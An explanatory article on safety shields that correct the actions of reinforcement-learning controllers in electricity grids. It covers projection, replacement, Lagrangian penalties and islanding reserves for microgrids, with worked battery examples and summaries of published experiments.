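# Safety shields for reinforcement learning in power-system control

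## How a shield corrects an agent's action

A safety shield is a component between a learning controller and the system it controls. It checks each action the controller proposes and replaces any that would break a constraint with one that would not. Shields matter most where a single bad decision can do damage, as in an electricity grid, where an overloaded cable or a voltage far outside its permitted range can trip protective equipment and leave customers without power.

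Grid operators have long computed their decisions by optimisation on a physical model. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains why researchers now also consider learning controllers. Wind and solar power, storage and power electronics make grids more uncertain and harder to model, and solving a large optimisation problem for every decision takes a lot of computing. A neural network needs heavy computation during training, but afterwards it returns an action almost at once. However, ordinary training does not force those actions to stay within the grid's limits.

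### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. At each time step the agent observes the *state* of its environment. For a grid controller the state might hold the present demand, the solar output, the charge left in each battery and the electricity price. The agent then chooses an *action*, such as a power set point for every battery and generator. The environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a single number that in energy problems is often the operating cost with a minus sign in front. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, nowadays usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

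$$g_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a euro that arrives ten steps later counts for about 35 cents.

Batteries and generators accept a continuous range of set points, and most algorithms for such problems train two networks side by side. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains how they work together. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates how much return a given action in a given state will bring, and each update shifts the actor towards actions with a higher estimate. The agent learns from a record of states, actions, rewards and next states because it has no formula for how the grid responds, so the accuracy of the critic's estimates is limited by the range of states and actions the agent has tried.

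The agent therefore needs *exploration*, which means trying actions other than the best one known so far. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) give exploration as one reason ordinary reinforcement learning offers no safety guarantee, because the agent learns what a harmful action does by taking it. They add that even after exploration ends, an agent that always takes the best action it knows may still pick an unsafe one.

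### The limits a grid controller must respect

Nearly every power-system problem involves the same few limits. Generation and consumption must balance at every point of the network. Each line has a rating, the most power it can carry without overheating. Voltages must stay inside a band, for instance within 5 per cent of the nominal value. A battery cannot go below empty or above full, and operators usually keep it in a narrower range. Generators have ramp rates, which limit how much their output can change from one step to the next.

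Limits on the action itself are easy to enforce, because a programmer can restrict the range of set points, but limits on the resulting state are much harder. Su and colleagues regard this as the main difficulty in training safe agents for power systems, since the equations that link set points to voltages and line flows are nonlinear and their solutions form a set with an awkward shape.

Limits also differ in how strictly they apply. A *hard constraint* must hold at every step, while a *soft constraint* allows some violation, for example by applying to an average over time or by holding with high probability. If a line rated at 80 kW carries 100 kW in one hour and 60 kW in the next, it meets its rating on average but exceeds it for an hour. Su and colleagues say that most grid limits must hold at every instant, and they count power balance, equipment limits, storage capacity and some voltage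 and stability limits as hard constraints. They treat others as soft by nature, such as an electric car owner's satisfaction with charging, and note that some voltage and line limits permit brief excursions.

### Why a price on violations is not a limit

The simplest way to tell an agent about a limit is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it breaks the limit, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. If overloading a line saves 5 euros an hour and the penalty is 4 euros, the agent does best by overloading the line. With a penalty of 400 euros, it may stay so far below the rating that it wastes capacity, or stop exploring that region at all. A reasonable value lies somewhere in between, but even then Su and colleagues expect the policy to stay near the boundary and occasionally cross it, because training improves a total in which cost savings can offset violations.

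Lagrangian methods find the price automatically. Write $J_R$ for the expected return of a policy with parameters θ, $J_C$ for its expected total of violations, and ε for the total that the designer will tolerate. The method then looks for

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_{\theta}\ \; J_R(\theta) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\theta) - \varepsilon\bigr).$$

Training improves the policy under the current penalty weight λ, which rises while violations exceed the tolerance and falls when they drop below it. This removes the need to guess the penalty, but it does not impose a hard constraint. λ responds to violations, so the agent must first commit some. $J_C$ is also an expectation over whole runs, so a policy can keep it low while breaking the limit at particular moments. Applying the penalty to each step's violation discourages violations but still does not rule them out.

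Su and colleagues report that Lagrangian methods are the most common form of safe reinforcement learning in power systems, and consider them well suited to low-risk tasks such as economic dispatch, which shares demand among generators at the lowest cost. The methods combine easily with existing algorithms and scale to large problems. Unlike a shield, they need no model of the system, because the agent learns about limits from experience.

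Penalties can eventually teach an agent to avoid unsafe actions. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone with a negative reward for collisions while a second aircraft tried to hit it. The drone learned to avoid collisions and earned about as much reward as a drone with a shield, but it collided many times first. The shielded drone never collided and finished learning in a fraction of the time.

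### Before the choice or after it

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), drawing on earlier work on components that enforce safety in running systems. An engineer first supplies a specification of what must never happen and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to actions, called the *shield model*. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "in the next step". An algorithm then uses the specification and the model to compute the shield, which must keep the specification satisfied both during and after training and forbid an action only if that action could lead to a violation.

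A shield can be placed before or after the agent. Placed before, it gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. Placed after, it lets safe actions through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. In this second position, the *proposed action* is the one the agent chose, the *executed action* is the one the system receives, and an *intervention* occurs each time they differ. A shield placed after the agent can protect a policy that has already finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield executes the first safe one.

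In one experiment, a simulated car learned to drive round a block, with a penalty for every crash into a wall. The car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than the car without one, which was still crashing when the simulation ended.

An example from the same work shows why a shield has to look further than the next step. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. To limit wear on the valve, each setting must last at least three seconds. The algorithm's shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, one second of inflow would be safe, but three seconds at the full rate with nobody drawing water would add 6 litres and fill the tank to its limit, and the controller would not be allowed to close the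 valve sooner.

Ramp rates create the same trap in a grid. Suppose a generator can lower its output by at most 20 kW per step, and the rating of its line will fall from 100 to 60 kW two steps from now. Setting the output to 90 kW for the next step breaks no limit at that step, but it is unsafe because the generator could then get down to only 70 kW by the time the lower rating applies.

The *safe action set* in a given state therefore contains the actions that, according to the shield model, keep all constraints satisfied now and leave a way to keep them satisfied later. If every action in the set leads only to states that again have at least one safe action, the shield has *recursive feasibility*. Writing $A(s)$ for the safe action set in state $s$, the condition is

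$$a \in A(s)\ \Rightarrow\ A(s') \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every next state } s' \text{ that can follow.}$$

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) bases its whole account of hard guarantees on the property that every safe action leads to a state that also has a safe action. By induction, if the system starts in a state with a safe action, the shield will always have one available. An engineer can obtain this property by computing a set of safe states in advance, or by having the shield predict several steps ahead and require the prediction to end in a region where a known controller can keep the system indefinitely.

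### Restrict, replace or project

Krasowski and colleagues sort shields by what they do to the action, and the choice affects both the computing and the learning.

Some shields restrict the agent's options before it chooses an action. When the options are finite, such as a list of switches to open, the shield checks each one, sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. The computation grows in proportion to the number of actions. Continuous actions are harder to restrict because the safe set can have almost any shape, and the policy's output must be fitted into it. One proposed method handles only safe sets that are boxes with the same centre as the full range of actions.

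Other shields replace an unsafe action with a safe one that may be unrelated to the agent's proposal. The shield can draw the substitute at random from the safe action set or take it from a *fallback policy*, a simple controller that engineers already trust. A fallback policy needs very little computing because the shield needs only one safe action. Other kinds of shields can also use a fallback policy when they find no acceptable correction.

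*Projection* keeps as much of the proposal as it can, by executing the closest action in the safe action set. If $a$ is the proposed action and the inequalities $h(s,\tilde a) \le 0$ describe the safe action set in state $s$, the executed action is

$$a^{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{\tilde a}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \tilde a - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s,\tilde a) \le 0.$$

The expression between the double bars is the difference between the candidate and the proposal, and its squared length is the sum of the squared changes to all the set points. A safe proposal is at distance zero from itself, so the shield leaves it unchanged.

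Markgraf and colleagues assume that the safe action set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two safe actions contains only safe actions. If the set is also closed, exactly one safe action is closest to any proposed action. A non-convex set can have several. For example, if a generator must either be off or run at 30 kW or more, a proposal of 15 kW has no unique correction because 0 and 30 kW are equally close. Engineers often avoid this problem by using a convex region inside the true safe action set, but this rules out the safe actions outside that region.

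Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and restriction on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and steadying a small drone. They tested five learning algorithms, with ten repetitions of each. All the shields kept the system safe. On the drone task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or restriction, and required fewer interventions. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation without a solution. The researchers advise against projection unless the user already has the constraints in a suitable mathematical form.

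Power engineers often have them in that form, which probably explains why projection is popular in their field. The same survey found 47 works with hard guarantees, of which six concern power systems, and four of those six use projection. The comparison on the drone may also not carry over to a grid. The pendulum has one control input and the drone has two, while a grid controller can have dozens, and choosing a random safe setting for dozens of devices could be very expensive.

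### Two batteries on one connection

A worked example makes the arithmetic of projection plain. Two batteries feed a site through a shared connection that can carry 80 kW. The agent proposes to discharge the first at 60 kW and the second at 50 kW, a total of 110 kW, which is 30 kW too much. The shield looks for the pair of set points $(x, y)$ that minimises

$$(x-60)^2 + (y-50)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y \le 80.$$

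Because the changes are squared, one large cut counts for more than two smaller cuts with the same total. Taking all 30 kW from one battery gives a sum of 900, while taking 15 kW from each gives 225 + 225 = 450, the smallest sum any split can give. The executed action is therefore 45 kW and 35 kW, and the connection carries exactly 80 kW.

Suppose discharging the first battery costs 2 cents per kWh in wear and discharging the second costs 6 cents. An hour at 45 and 35 kW then costs 0.90 + 2.10 = 3.00 euros. If the first battery can deliver all 80 kW, the hour costs 1.60 euros. The closest safe action is nearly twice as expensive as the cheapest one because the formula measures distance in kilowatts and does not include prices.

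A designer can measure distance differently. If the formula gives the squared change in the cheap battery's power three times the weight of the squared change in the expensive battery's, the shield cuts 7.5 kW from the cheap battery and 22.5 kW from the expensive one. The hour then costs 2.70 euros, which is less than 3.00 but still far above 1.60. Putting the full operating cost into the formula would close the gap, but the shield would then be solving the dispatch problem itself, leaving the agent little to do.

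### What a shield costs

The price difference between the two batteries is an instance of *lost optimality*, the first drawback to look for in any power-system application. Published results seem to conflict on whether this loss is unavoidable. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, point out that projection ensures safety by construction, but the corrected policy may not be optimal if the agent learned without taking the projection into account. Oh (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proves that if the shield is sufficiently permissive, an agent that learns the best policy behind it and then runs behind the same shield performs as well in the long run as the best safe policy.

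The two results are compatible, as the battery example shows. An agent that trains behind the shield receives a reward based on the 3.00 euros. On another occasion it can try 80 and 0 kW, which the shield passes unchanged, and discover that this is cheaper. An agent that trained without the 80 kW limit and is shielded only in service cannot learn this, so its proposals keep producing the more expensive correction. Oh's theorem also requires the shield to be permissive. If the shield model is cautious and allows only 70 kW through the connection, the agent cannot use the remaining 10 kW, however long it trains. The theorem also describes the long run, so it does not establish how good the agent will be after an amount of training that is practical for a project. In Oh's experiments, shielded agents matched or beat unshielded ones without a single violation, but the experiments used Safety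 Gymnasium, a set of test tasks from robotics rather than power systems.

Könighofer and colleagues measured the effect of a shield's permissiveness in a second drone experiment, where gusts of wind could push the aircraft into a building. A shield that tolerated no risk sent the drone on a long detour, which led to a lower final reward. Shields that accepted a collision risk of 3 or 5 per cent over the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, and agents with these shields learned faster and earned more reward than the agent with no shield. A shield that enforces a hard constraint cannot accept such a risk, so it must rely on a good model to avoid restricting the agent unnecessarily.

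A shield also changes how the agent learns. It sometimes helps by keeping the agent out of regions where there is nothing useful to find, which is one explanation for the faster training in several of these experiments. It can also hide information. Proposals of 70 and 60 kW from the two batteries and of 60 and 50 kW both lead to the same executed action, 45 and 35 kW, so the agent can't learn from the reward which proposal was closer to correct. This is called *action aliasing*. Projection also concentrates experience on the boundary of the safe action set. Krasowski and colleagues observed that a few unsafe proposals in a row could push the system into states where very few safe actions remained.

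Many designers add an *intervention penalty*, which reduces the reward whenever the shield changes the agent's action, often in proportion to the square of the change's size. The evidence on it is mixed. In Krasowski and colleagues' drone task, the penalty gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions for both projection and replacement. But in one of Alshiekh and colleagues' grid-world puzzles, only an agent trained without the penalty found the shortest route, while agents trained with it settled on a longer one. Neither group suggests that a penalty allows the shield to be removed after training, since the final policy can still propose unsafe actions.

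The last drawback is *computation and modelling effort*. When the constraints are linear, projection with a squared distance is a quadratic program, which solvers handle efficiently. Many devices and nonlinear network equations increase the computation, which must finish within every control step. Building the shield model can take more work than running it. The model must describe how the system responds to each action, including the worst disturbance it may face, and the guarantee covers only the behaviour described. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield does not have to guard against behaviour that the model rules out. If a battery model overstates what the ageing cells can deliver, the shield will approve discharge plans that the battery cannot carry out. For this reason, Su and colleagues recommend conservative operating margins and fallback mechanisms, but the agent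 cannot use the capacity reserved as margin.

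## Dispatching a microgrid that must survive disconnection

A microgrid is a small network of consumers, generators and batteries that normally trades power with the outside grid but can also run alone, which engineers call *islanding*. A storm or a fault can cut the outside connection without warning, so some microgrids must be ready to island at any moment. Dispatching power at the lowest cost makes this harder because it tends to empty the batteries when outside power is expensive.

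For example, a site might have a battery storing 70 kWh and consumers that draw a steady 20 kW. The site must be able to run for three hours without the outside grid, which takes 60 kWh. An agent proposes to discharge the battery at 30 kW for the next hour, supplying 20 kW to the consumers and selling 10 kW. This is within the battery's own limits, but it would leave 40 kWh, enough for only two hours without the grid. The shield therefore cuts the discharge to 10 kW, which leaves 60 kWh. To meet demand, the site now buys 10 kW instead of selling 10 kW.

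*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022) presents a shield that computes such a reserve for any number of batteries. The agent sets the power of every battery and every outside connection, while the output of solar panels and wind turbines depends on the weather. The shield model tracks the energy in each battery, accounting for conversion losses and self-discharge, and checks that total supply equals total demand.

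### Working backwards from the end of an outage

With a steady 20 kW of demand, the reserve is that demand multiplied by the length of the outage. The calculation is less obvious when solar power arrives partway through. Suppose the battery can hold 100 kWh and solar output exceeds demand by 30 kW in the second hour. The shield starts at the end of the outage, where any charge from empty to full is acceptable, and calculates what the battery must have held one hour earlier. It repeats this step until it reaches the start of the outage. The table reads from the bottom up.

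| Moment | What happens in the following hour | Safe charge |
|---|---|---|
| Start of hour 1 | battery supplies 20 kW | 20 to 90 kWh |
| Start of hour 2 | battery absorbs 30 kW | 0 to 70 kWh |
| Start of hour 3 | battery supplies 20 kW | 20 to 100 kWh |
| End of outage | – | 0 to 100 kWh |

The three hours together use only 10 kWh more than the solar panels supply, but a battery that started with 10 kWh would be empty halfway through the first hour. Working backwards reveals this shortfall because it applies the battery's limits at every step. It also gives an upper limit on the starting charge. A battery that started at 95 kWh would not have room for all the surplus in the second hour, and the model doesn't include a way to reduce the panels' output.

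For several batteries, the same step takes the form

$$\mathcal X_{t-1} = A^{-1}\bigl(\mathcal X_t \oplus (-B_{t-1})\,\mathcal U_{t-1}\bigr)\ \cap\ \mathcal X^{\text{lim}}.$$

Here $\mathcal X_t$ is the set of safe charge levels at time $t$, and $\mathcal U_{t-1}$ contains every combination of battery powers that meets demand exactly without the outside grid. The matrix $B$ converts power into a change of charge, and $A$ accounts for self-discharge. The symbol ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. The last term removes charge levels the batteries cannot hold.

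The shield calculates which charge levels would let the microgrid survive an outage that begins at the next time step. It accepts an action only if the resulting charge levels are in this safe set. The required reserve changes through the day with the forecasts of demand and generation.

### Why two batteries need a many-sided set

Two batteries that can each deliver at most 3.5 kW must together supply a house with 5 kW for an hour. Ignoring losses, they need 5 kWh between them, but whether the house is safe also depends on how that energy is split. If one holds 1 kWh and the other 6 kWh, the fuller battery can deliver only 3.5 kWh in the hour, so the pair falls short at 4.5 kWh. Each battery needs at least 1.5 kWh, and the two together need at least 5 kWh. On a chart with one battery's charge on each axis, the safe set is a rectangle with a corner cut off. More batteries and more time steps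 add further edges.

Eichelbeck and colleagues describe these shapes as *constrained zonotopes*:

$$\bigl\{\, c + G\beta \ :\ -1 \le \beta_i \le 1,\ \ F\beta = b \,\bigr\}.$$

The description adds scaled directions, the columns of $G$, to a centre $c$. Each scaling factor lies between −1 and 1, and linear equations constrain the factors. In the example, each battery's power is 1.75 + 1.75β kW, which runs from 0 to 3.5 kW as β goes from −1 to 1. Requiring a total of 5 kW gives β₁ + β₂ ≈ 0.86. The combinations that satisfy this constraint are exactly those in which each battery supplies between 1.5 and 3.5 kW and the two add up to 5 kW.

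Constrained zonotopes are used here to limit computing time. The backward step adds sets, intersects them and multiplies them by matrices. Polytopes, the general family of flat-sided shapes, also allow these operations, but the work of adding two of them grows exponentially with the number of batteries. With constrained zonotopes, the work for every operation grows only polynomially.

The shield also assumes that during an outage all batteries charge together or discharge together, so that none wastes energy by charging another. This rules out some workable plans, such as moving energy from a full battery to an empty one before a peak in demand. The computed safe set can therefore be smaller than the true one, so the shield may reject some safe actions, but this does not weaken its guarantee.

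### Turning the check into a quadratic program

The shield projects each proposal onto the set points that balance supply and demand, respect the power ratings, and lead to a safe charge level. This projection is a quadratic program only if every condition is linear, and two of them are not linear yet.

One is membership of the safe set. The constrained zonotope solves this by adding the factors β to the list of unknowns. The solver then searches for set points $\tilde u$ and factors β that satisfy

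$$A x_t + \tilde B \tilde u = c + G\beta, \qquad F\beta = b, \qquad -1 \le \beta_i \le 1.$$

The left side of the first equation is the charge after the action, and the right side is a point in the safe set. The conditions are all linear, and if they have a solution, the action leads to a safe state.

The other difficulty is that a battery loses energy when charging and discharging, at different rates per unit of stored energy, so the model changes when the power changes sign. Eichelbeck and colleagues split each battery's power into a charging part and a discharging part, each with its own efficiency. The resulting program allows both parts to be non-zero at once. Near the lower limit this is harmless, because doing both only wastes energy in the model and cannot overstate how much is stored. Near the upper limit, however, the program could understate the stored energy by including losses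 that a real battery would not have.

### The household experiment

The test case is a house with a solar panel, two identical batteries and one outside connection that can carry 5 kW. Each battery is rated at 3.5 kW and must hold between 0.34 and 6.54 kWh. The controller acts once a minute, and the house must always be able to survive one hour, or 60 steps, without the outside connection. Demand and solar output come from 220 days of measurements, and Eichelbeck and colleagues used 100 of those days, chosen at random, for training.

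Two agents were trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The first trained behind the full shield. The baseline agent had a partial shield that enforced power balance, power ratings and battery limits but not the islanding reserve. Instead, its reward included a penalty proportional to any missing reserve. Both agents' rewards also included an intervention penalty.

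The fully shielded agent reached a higher mean reward, although the two agents' operating costs were similar during training. The baseline's reward was lower because it kept incurring penalties for missing reserve. The penalties reduced its violations, but it was still breaking the constraint after its reward had converged.

After training, the researchers also ran the shielded agent with only the baseline's partial shield. The results cover 50 simulated days, although they mention only 20 evaluation days when describing the set-up.

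| | Full shield | Same agent, islanding safeguard removed | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest reserve shortfall (kWh) | 0.000000061 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Mean cost per day (no unit given) | 122.69 | 121.39 | 114.34 |
| Mean penalty per day | 120.96 | 128.16 | 156.10 |
| Longest computation (seconds) | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The agent trained with the shield learned to keep more energy in reserve, but it still needed the shield. For a house drawing 1 kW, a shortfall of 0.40 kWh would shorten the hour of off-grid operation by 24 minutes. The shortfall measure may understate the problem for the two unshielded controllers, because it adds the charge of both batteries and so misses cases where the total is sufficient but badly divided between them.

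The tiny shortfall under the full shield comes from the solver. Numerical solvers stop when a solution meets the constraints to within a set tolerance, here 10⁻⁸. Since the closest safe action usually lies on the boundary of the safe set, the solver's answer can fall just outside it. The largest shortfall is 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ kWh, about a fifth of a joule. A designer can remove it by tightening the reserve requirement by slightly more than the numerical error.

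The fully shielded agent cost about 7 per cent more per day than the baseline. Removing the islanding safeguard from the same agent saved only about 1 per cent, so most of the difference came from what the two agents had learned. It is unclear how far this applies to other sites. The microgrid bought electricity at a constant 0.30 euros per kWh and sold it at 0.06, so there were no cheap hours to charge in. The cost model also included 0.15 euros of battery wear for each kWh charged or discharged. Storing a kWh and using it later therefore cost about as much in wear as it saved in purchases, so the agents had little to gain from clever dispatch.

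### A reserve that changes with conditions

A larger study better shows how much a changing reserve can save. *Readiness-Constrained Pre-Islanding Dispatch for Military Microgrids* (Looney, Weathers and Judson, 2026) applies the same backward reasoning to a simulated military base that must run without the grid for 14 days. Its controller uses ordinary optimisation instead of learning. The base has a 16 MWh battery, solar panels and 13 diesel generators, so the battery charge it needs also depends on how much fuel is left.

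Over one simulated week, the required battery charge ranged from zero, in 47 of the 168 hours, to 13.79 MWh. Dispatching on cost alone left the battery below the requirement in 78 hours. Enforcing this changing requirement raised the week's operating cost by 384 dollars, or 0.30 per cent. A fixed reserve of 8 MWh cost more on average than the changing one and still fell short in 32 hours. Keeping the battery full avoided every shortfall, but its average extra cost was about seven times that of the changing reserve.

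The backward computation took 53 hours for all the cases in the study. Looney and colleagues ran it in advance and stored the results, so looking up a requirement during operation added less than a millisecond.

### What the guarantee assumes

The household shield guarantees survival only if demand and generation stay within the forecast's error bounds. Eichelbeck and colleagues widen these bounds with the forecast horizon and plan the reserve for the highest demand and lowest generation within them. They created their forecasts by adding noise to smoothed measurements, so they knew how large the added noise could be. An operator with a real forecast has to estimate the bounds, and weather can push the error beyond them.

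*CommonPower* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2024) demonstrates the effect of a forecast error using a software toolkit for testing grid controllers. A controller had to keep a house between 20 and 22 °C for 48 hours, using the previous day's outdoor temperatures as its forecast. The forecast was too warm for a long stretch. An optimising controller that assumed the forecast was correct failed after about 30 hours, while versions that planned for the whole range of possible errors stayed within the limits.

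Planning for low generation protects against a shortage of power but not a surplus. If the sun comes out during an outage while the batteries are nearly full, the extra power has nowhere to go in the model. This is probably easy to fix in practice, since many solar inverters can reduce their output.

Recursive feasibility is a further assumption. The backward computation shows that the microgrid can survive an outage that starts now, but not that it can always build up the reserve it will need an hour from now. If the single battery from the earlier example holds exactly 60 kWh and an hour of 50 kW demand is about to enter the three-hour window, the reserve must rise to 90 kWh within an hour. The outside connection would have to carry 50 kW, with 20 kW for the consumers and 30 kW for charging. If it can carry only 40 kW, the battery reaches 80 kWh and no safe action exists.

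Eichelbeck and colleagues assume that the components are large enough for the chosen outage. Their correction looks one step ahead, but they note that the same method works with several steps. Looking further ahead would let the battery in the example start charging earlier.

Looney and colleagues' requirement assumes that generators available at the start of the outage keep working throughout. When they simulated failures, a 1 in 5,000 chance of each generator failing in each hour lowered the share of 14-day outages survived from 100 to 94 per cent. At 1 in 1,000, the share fell to 31 per cent. Such failures matter far less over an hour in a single house, but the reserve does not protect against a battery or inverter breaking down.

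The choice of limits the shield enforces also matters. Vemula and Gajula (2026), in *Adaptive Reliability Reserves for Residential Battery Fleets*, simulated home batteries in Houston that traded on the electricity market and also served as backup. A correction layer kept every battery within its physical limits, but the PPO agent chose the size of the reserve. Across ten training runs, the share of outages in which the battery covered the first five hours, or the whole outage if shorter, ranged from 31 to 96 per cent. The layer worked as designed in every run, but backup service was not among its constraints.

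They then added a rule that charges the batteries to 90 per cent whenever a severe-weather alert is active, and proved that it secures five hours of backup if the warning is long enough and demand stays within certain limits. In a replay of the 2021 winter storm Uri, the rule raised the selected agent's success rate from 70 to 98 per cent. But of 41 large county outages between 2019 and 2025, only about a fifth came with the four hours of continuous warning that the largest batteries might need to charge. Eichelbeck and colleagues' shield enforces its reserve at all times, so it does not depend on a warning.

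### The nearest safe action or the most valuable one

The closest safe action can be an expensive one, as in the earlier example of two batteries with different wear costs. Hou, Vergara and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Energy System Scheduling Using A Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, drop the proposal altogether. They train an actor and a critic as usual, then discard the actor. In service, a solver searches the allowed actions for the one to which the critic assigns the highest value:

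$$a^{\text{exec}} = \arg\max_{\tilde a}\ Q_\theta(s,\tilde a) \quad \text{subject to the constraints on } \tilde a.$$

Here $Q_\theta$ is the critic. Maximising a neural network exactly is usually difficult, but each unit in this one simply outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. Hou and colleagues give each unit a variable that is 1 when the unit outputs zero and 0 when it outputs the sum. Linear equations can then describe the whole network, and the search becomes a *mixed-integer program*, an optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Power balance and the generators' ramp rates add further linear constraints.

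The test system had three generators, one battery and an outside connection limited to 30 kW. Over 30 test days, the method cost 13.7 per cent more than an optimal plan made with full knowledge of the future, and supply always matched demand. Three standard algorithms without such a correction cost 31 to 52 per cent more than the optimal plan and left power imbalances. The method took 17 seconds to compute, compared with 4 to 5 for the others, but this is acceptable when decisions are an hour apart. Computation time depends mainly on the size of the neural network, so a larger microgrid need not slow the method much if the neural network stays small.

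The method depends on the critic's accuracy. At one peak hour, it ran the most expensive generator when the perfect plan did not, which Hou and colleagues attribute to errors in the estimated values. Searching for the highest-value action is especially vulnerable to these errors because the search will pick an action whose value the critic has overestimated. Projection stays near the action the policy proposed, so the critic's errors affect it only through what the policy learned.

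Hou and colleagues also apply the constraints only after training. During training, a penalty discourages imbalances but does not prevent them, so the agent can be trained this way in a simulator but not on a real microgrid. They compared their method with a shield that learned its correction from data and never fully removed the imbalance. They did not compare it with a projection that uses an exact model, like that of Eichelbeck and colleagues, so it is unclear which is better for dispatch. Membership of a constrained zonotope is a set of linear conditions, so in principle an engineer could combine the two methods by adding the islanding reserve to the mixed-integer program.

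### Adding the network

The household shield balances total supply and demand, but it does not calculate the power flow in each cable. This hardly matters for a single house, but in a larger microgrid one cable can be overloaded even when total supply equals total demand. The model also ignores losses. If the cables in the one-battery example lose 5 per cent of the power, the battery must supply about 21 kW to deliver 20 kW, and the 60 kWh reserve runs out nine minutes early.

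The shield accounts for only active power, the part that does useful work. Alternating current also involves reactive power, which flows back and forth between devices and the grid. Reactive power takes up cable capacity and strongly affects voltage, so a shield that leaves it out cannot guarantee safe voltages.

*CommonPower* added a widely used simplification called DC power flow, which estimates the active power on each line with linear equations but leaves out voltage and reactive power. To save computing time, it enforces line limits only for the forecast, not for the full range of forecast errors. *CommonPower* still lists constraints for contingencies such as islanding as future work.

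More recent dispatch methods include the full AC equations, though often without a reinforcement-learning shield. *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) corrects a neural network's output using nonlinear equations for power and voltage along a distribution line. It first finds a point certain to be within the limits, then searches between that point and the network's output, halving the interval at each test and keeping the furthest point that passes. The result satisfies the equations but need not be the safe action closest to the network's output. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) does use a shield, which corrects the actions of several learning agents when those actions would lead to unsafe voltages. The agents converged more efficiently than two versions that relied on penalties.

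Other recent work keeps the network limits outside the shield. Huang, Yang and Wang handle voltage and line limits with a Lagrangian method in *Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* (2026). In *Reference-Free Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Grid-Friendly Tie-Line Power Shaping* (2026), a shield for an industrial microgrid enforces the plant's production rules and storage limits.

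None of these methods combines an islanding reserve with full AC limits in a shield around a learning agent. Computing time may no longer be the main obstacle. Su and colleagues named efficiency in large grids as an open problem for safe reinforcement learning in dispatch. *Convex Inner Approximations for Safe AC Dispatch With Device Dynamics* (Zhu, 2026) has since shown that a quadratic program can keep dispatch within AC limits under bounded errors in demand by working inside a simpler region known to be safe. All 160 dispatch changes tested on two standard test grids stayed within the limits, and a cycle took a median of 1.82 seconds on a synthetic grid with 3,200 connection points. Zhu's method has no learning agent, but its quadratic program has the form a projection shield needs.

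## What projection does to learning: an energy management experiment

Most of the extra cost in the household experiment came from what the agent had learned while training with the shield. In a study whose final version was published in March 2026, Markgraf and colleagues examine how projection alters learning. They prove several results and test them on four simulated tasks, including running a building's battery and heat pump.

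### The shield as part of the system or part of the policy

When a shield changes an action, the training record can store either the action the agent proposed or the one the system received. For the two batteries on the 80 kW connection, the agent proposed 60 and 50 kW, and the system received 45 and 35 kW.

With an *environment-side shield*, the record pairs the proposed 60 and 50 kW with the reward that followed. The shield is an unseen part of the system being controlled, and the agent has to learn its effects from experience. The learning algorithm is unchanged, so any proof that it converges still applies, but Könighofer and colleagues add the condition that the shield must follow the same rule throughout training. If an operator lowers the connection's limit to 70 kW halfway through, and the agent's observations do not include the limit, the same proposal in the same state starts to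 have different results, and the critic's estimates are out of date.

With a *policy-side shield*, the projection becomes the last stage of the policy, and the record shows 45 and 35 kW. Training must then calculate how a small change in the network's weights would change the executed action, which requires differentiating through the projection. Software called a differentiable optimisation layer does this by solving the projection and computing how the solution would change if the proposal changed.

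The distinction matters only in training. After training, both versions consist of a network that proposes an action and a projection that corrects it, so they give the same guarantee and need the same amount of computation for each decision.

### The same best policy, and sometimes the same updates

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements have the same optimal value function, meaning that the best policy earns the same expected return under both from every state that has a safe action. The proof follows one control step, in which the network proposes an action based on the state, the shield determines the executed action, and that action leads to a reward and a new state. The arrangements differ only in whether the shield is treated as part of the environment or part of the policy. This does not affect the batteries, so a given network earns the same return either way. An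 environment-side shield also passes safe proposals unchanged, so a designer can reproduce any safe policy behind it by proposing that policy's actions directly.

Training rarely finds the best policy when states and actions are continuous, so the route it takes matters more in practice. For one family of algorithms, even the route is identical. These algorithms use a *stochastic policy*, which outputs a probability distribution, usually a bell curve around a mean, and draws each proposal from it. Their critic estimates only the value $v(s)$ of a state. They judge an action by comparing what followed with what the critic expected:

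$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t).$$

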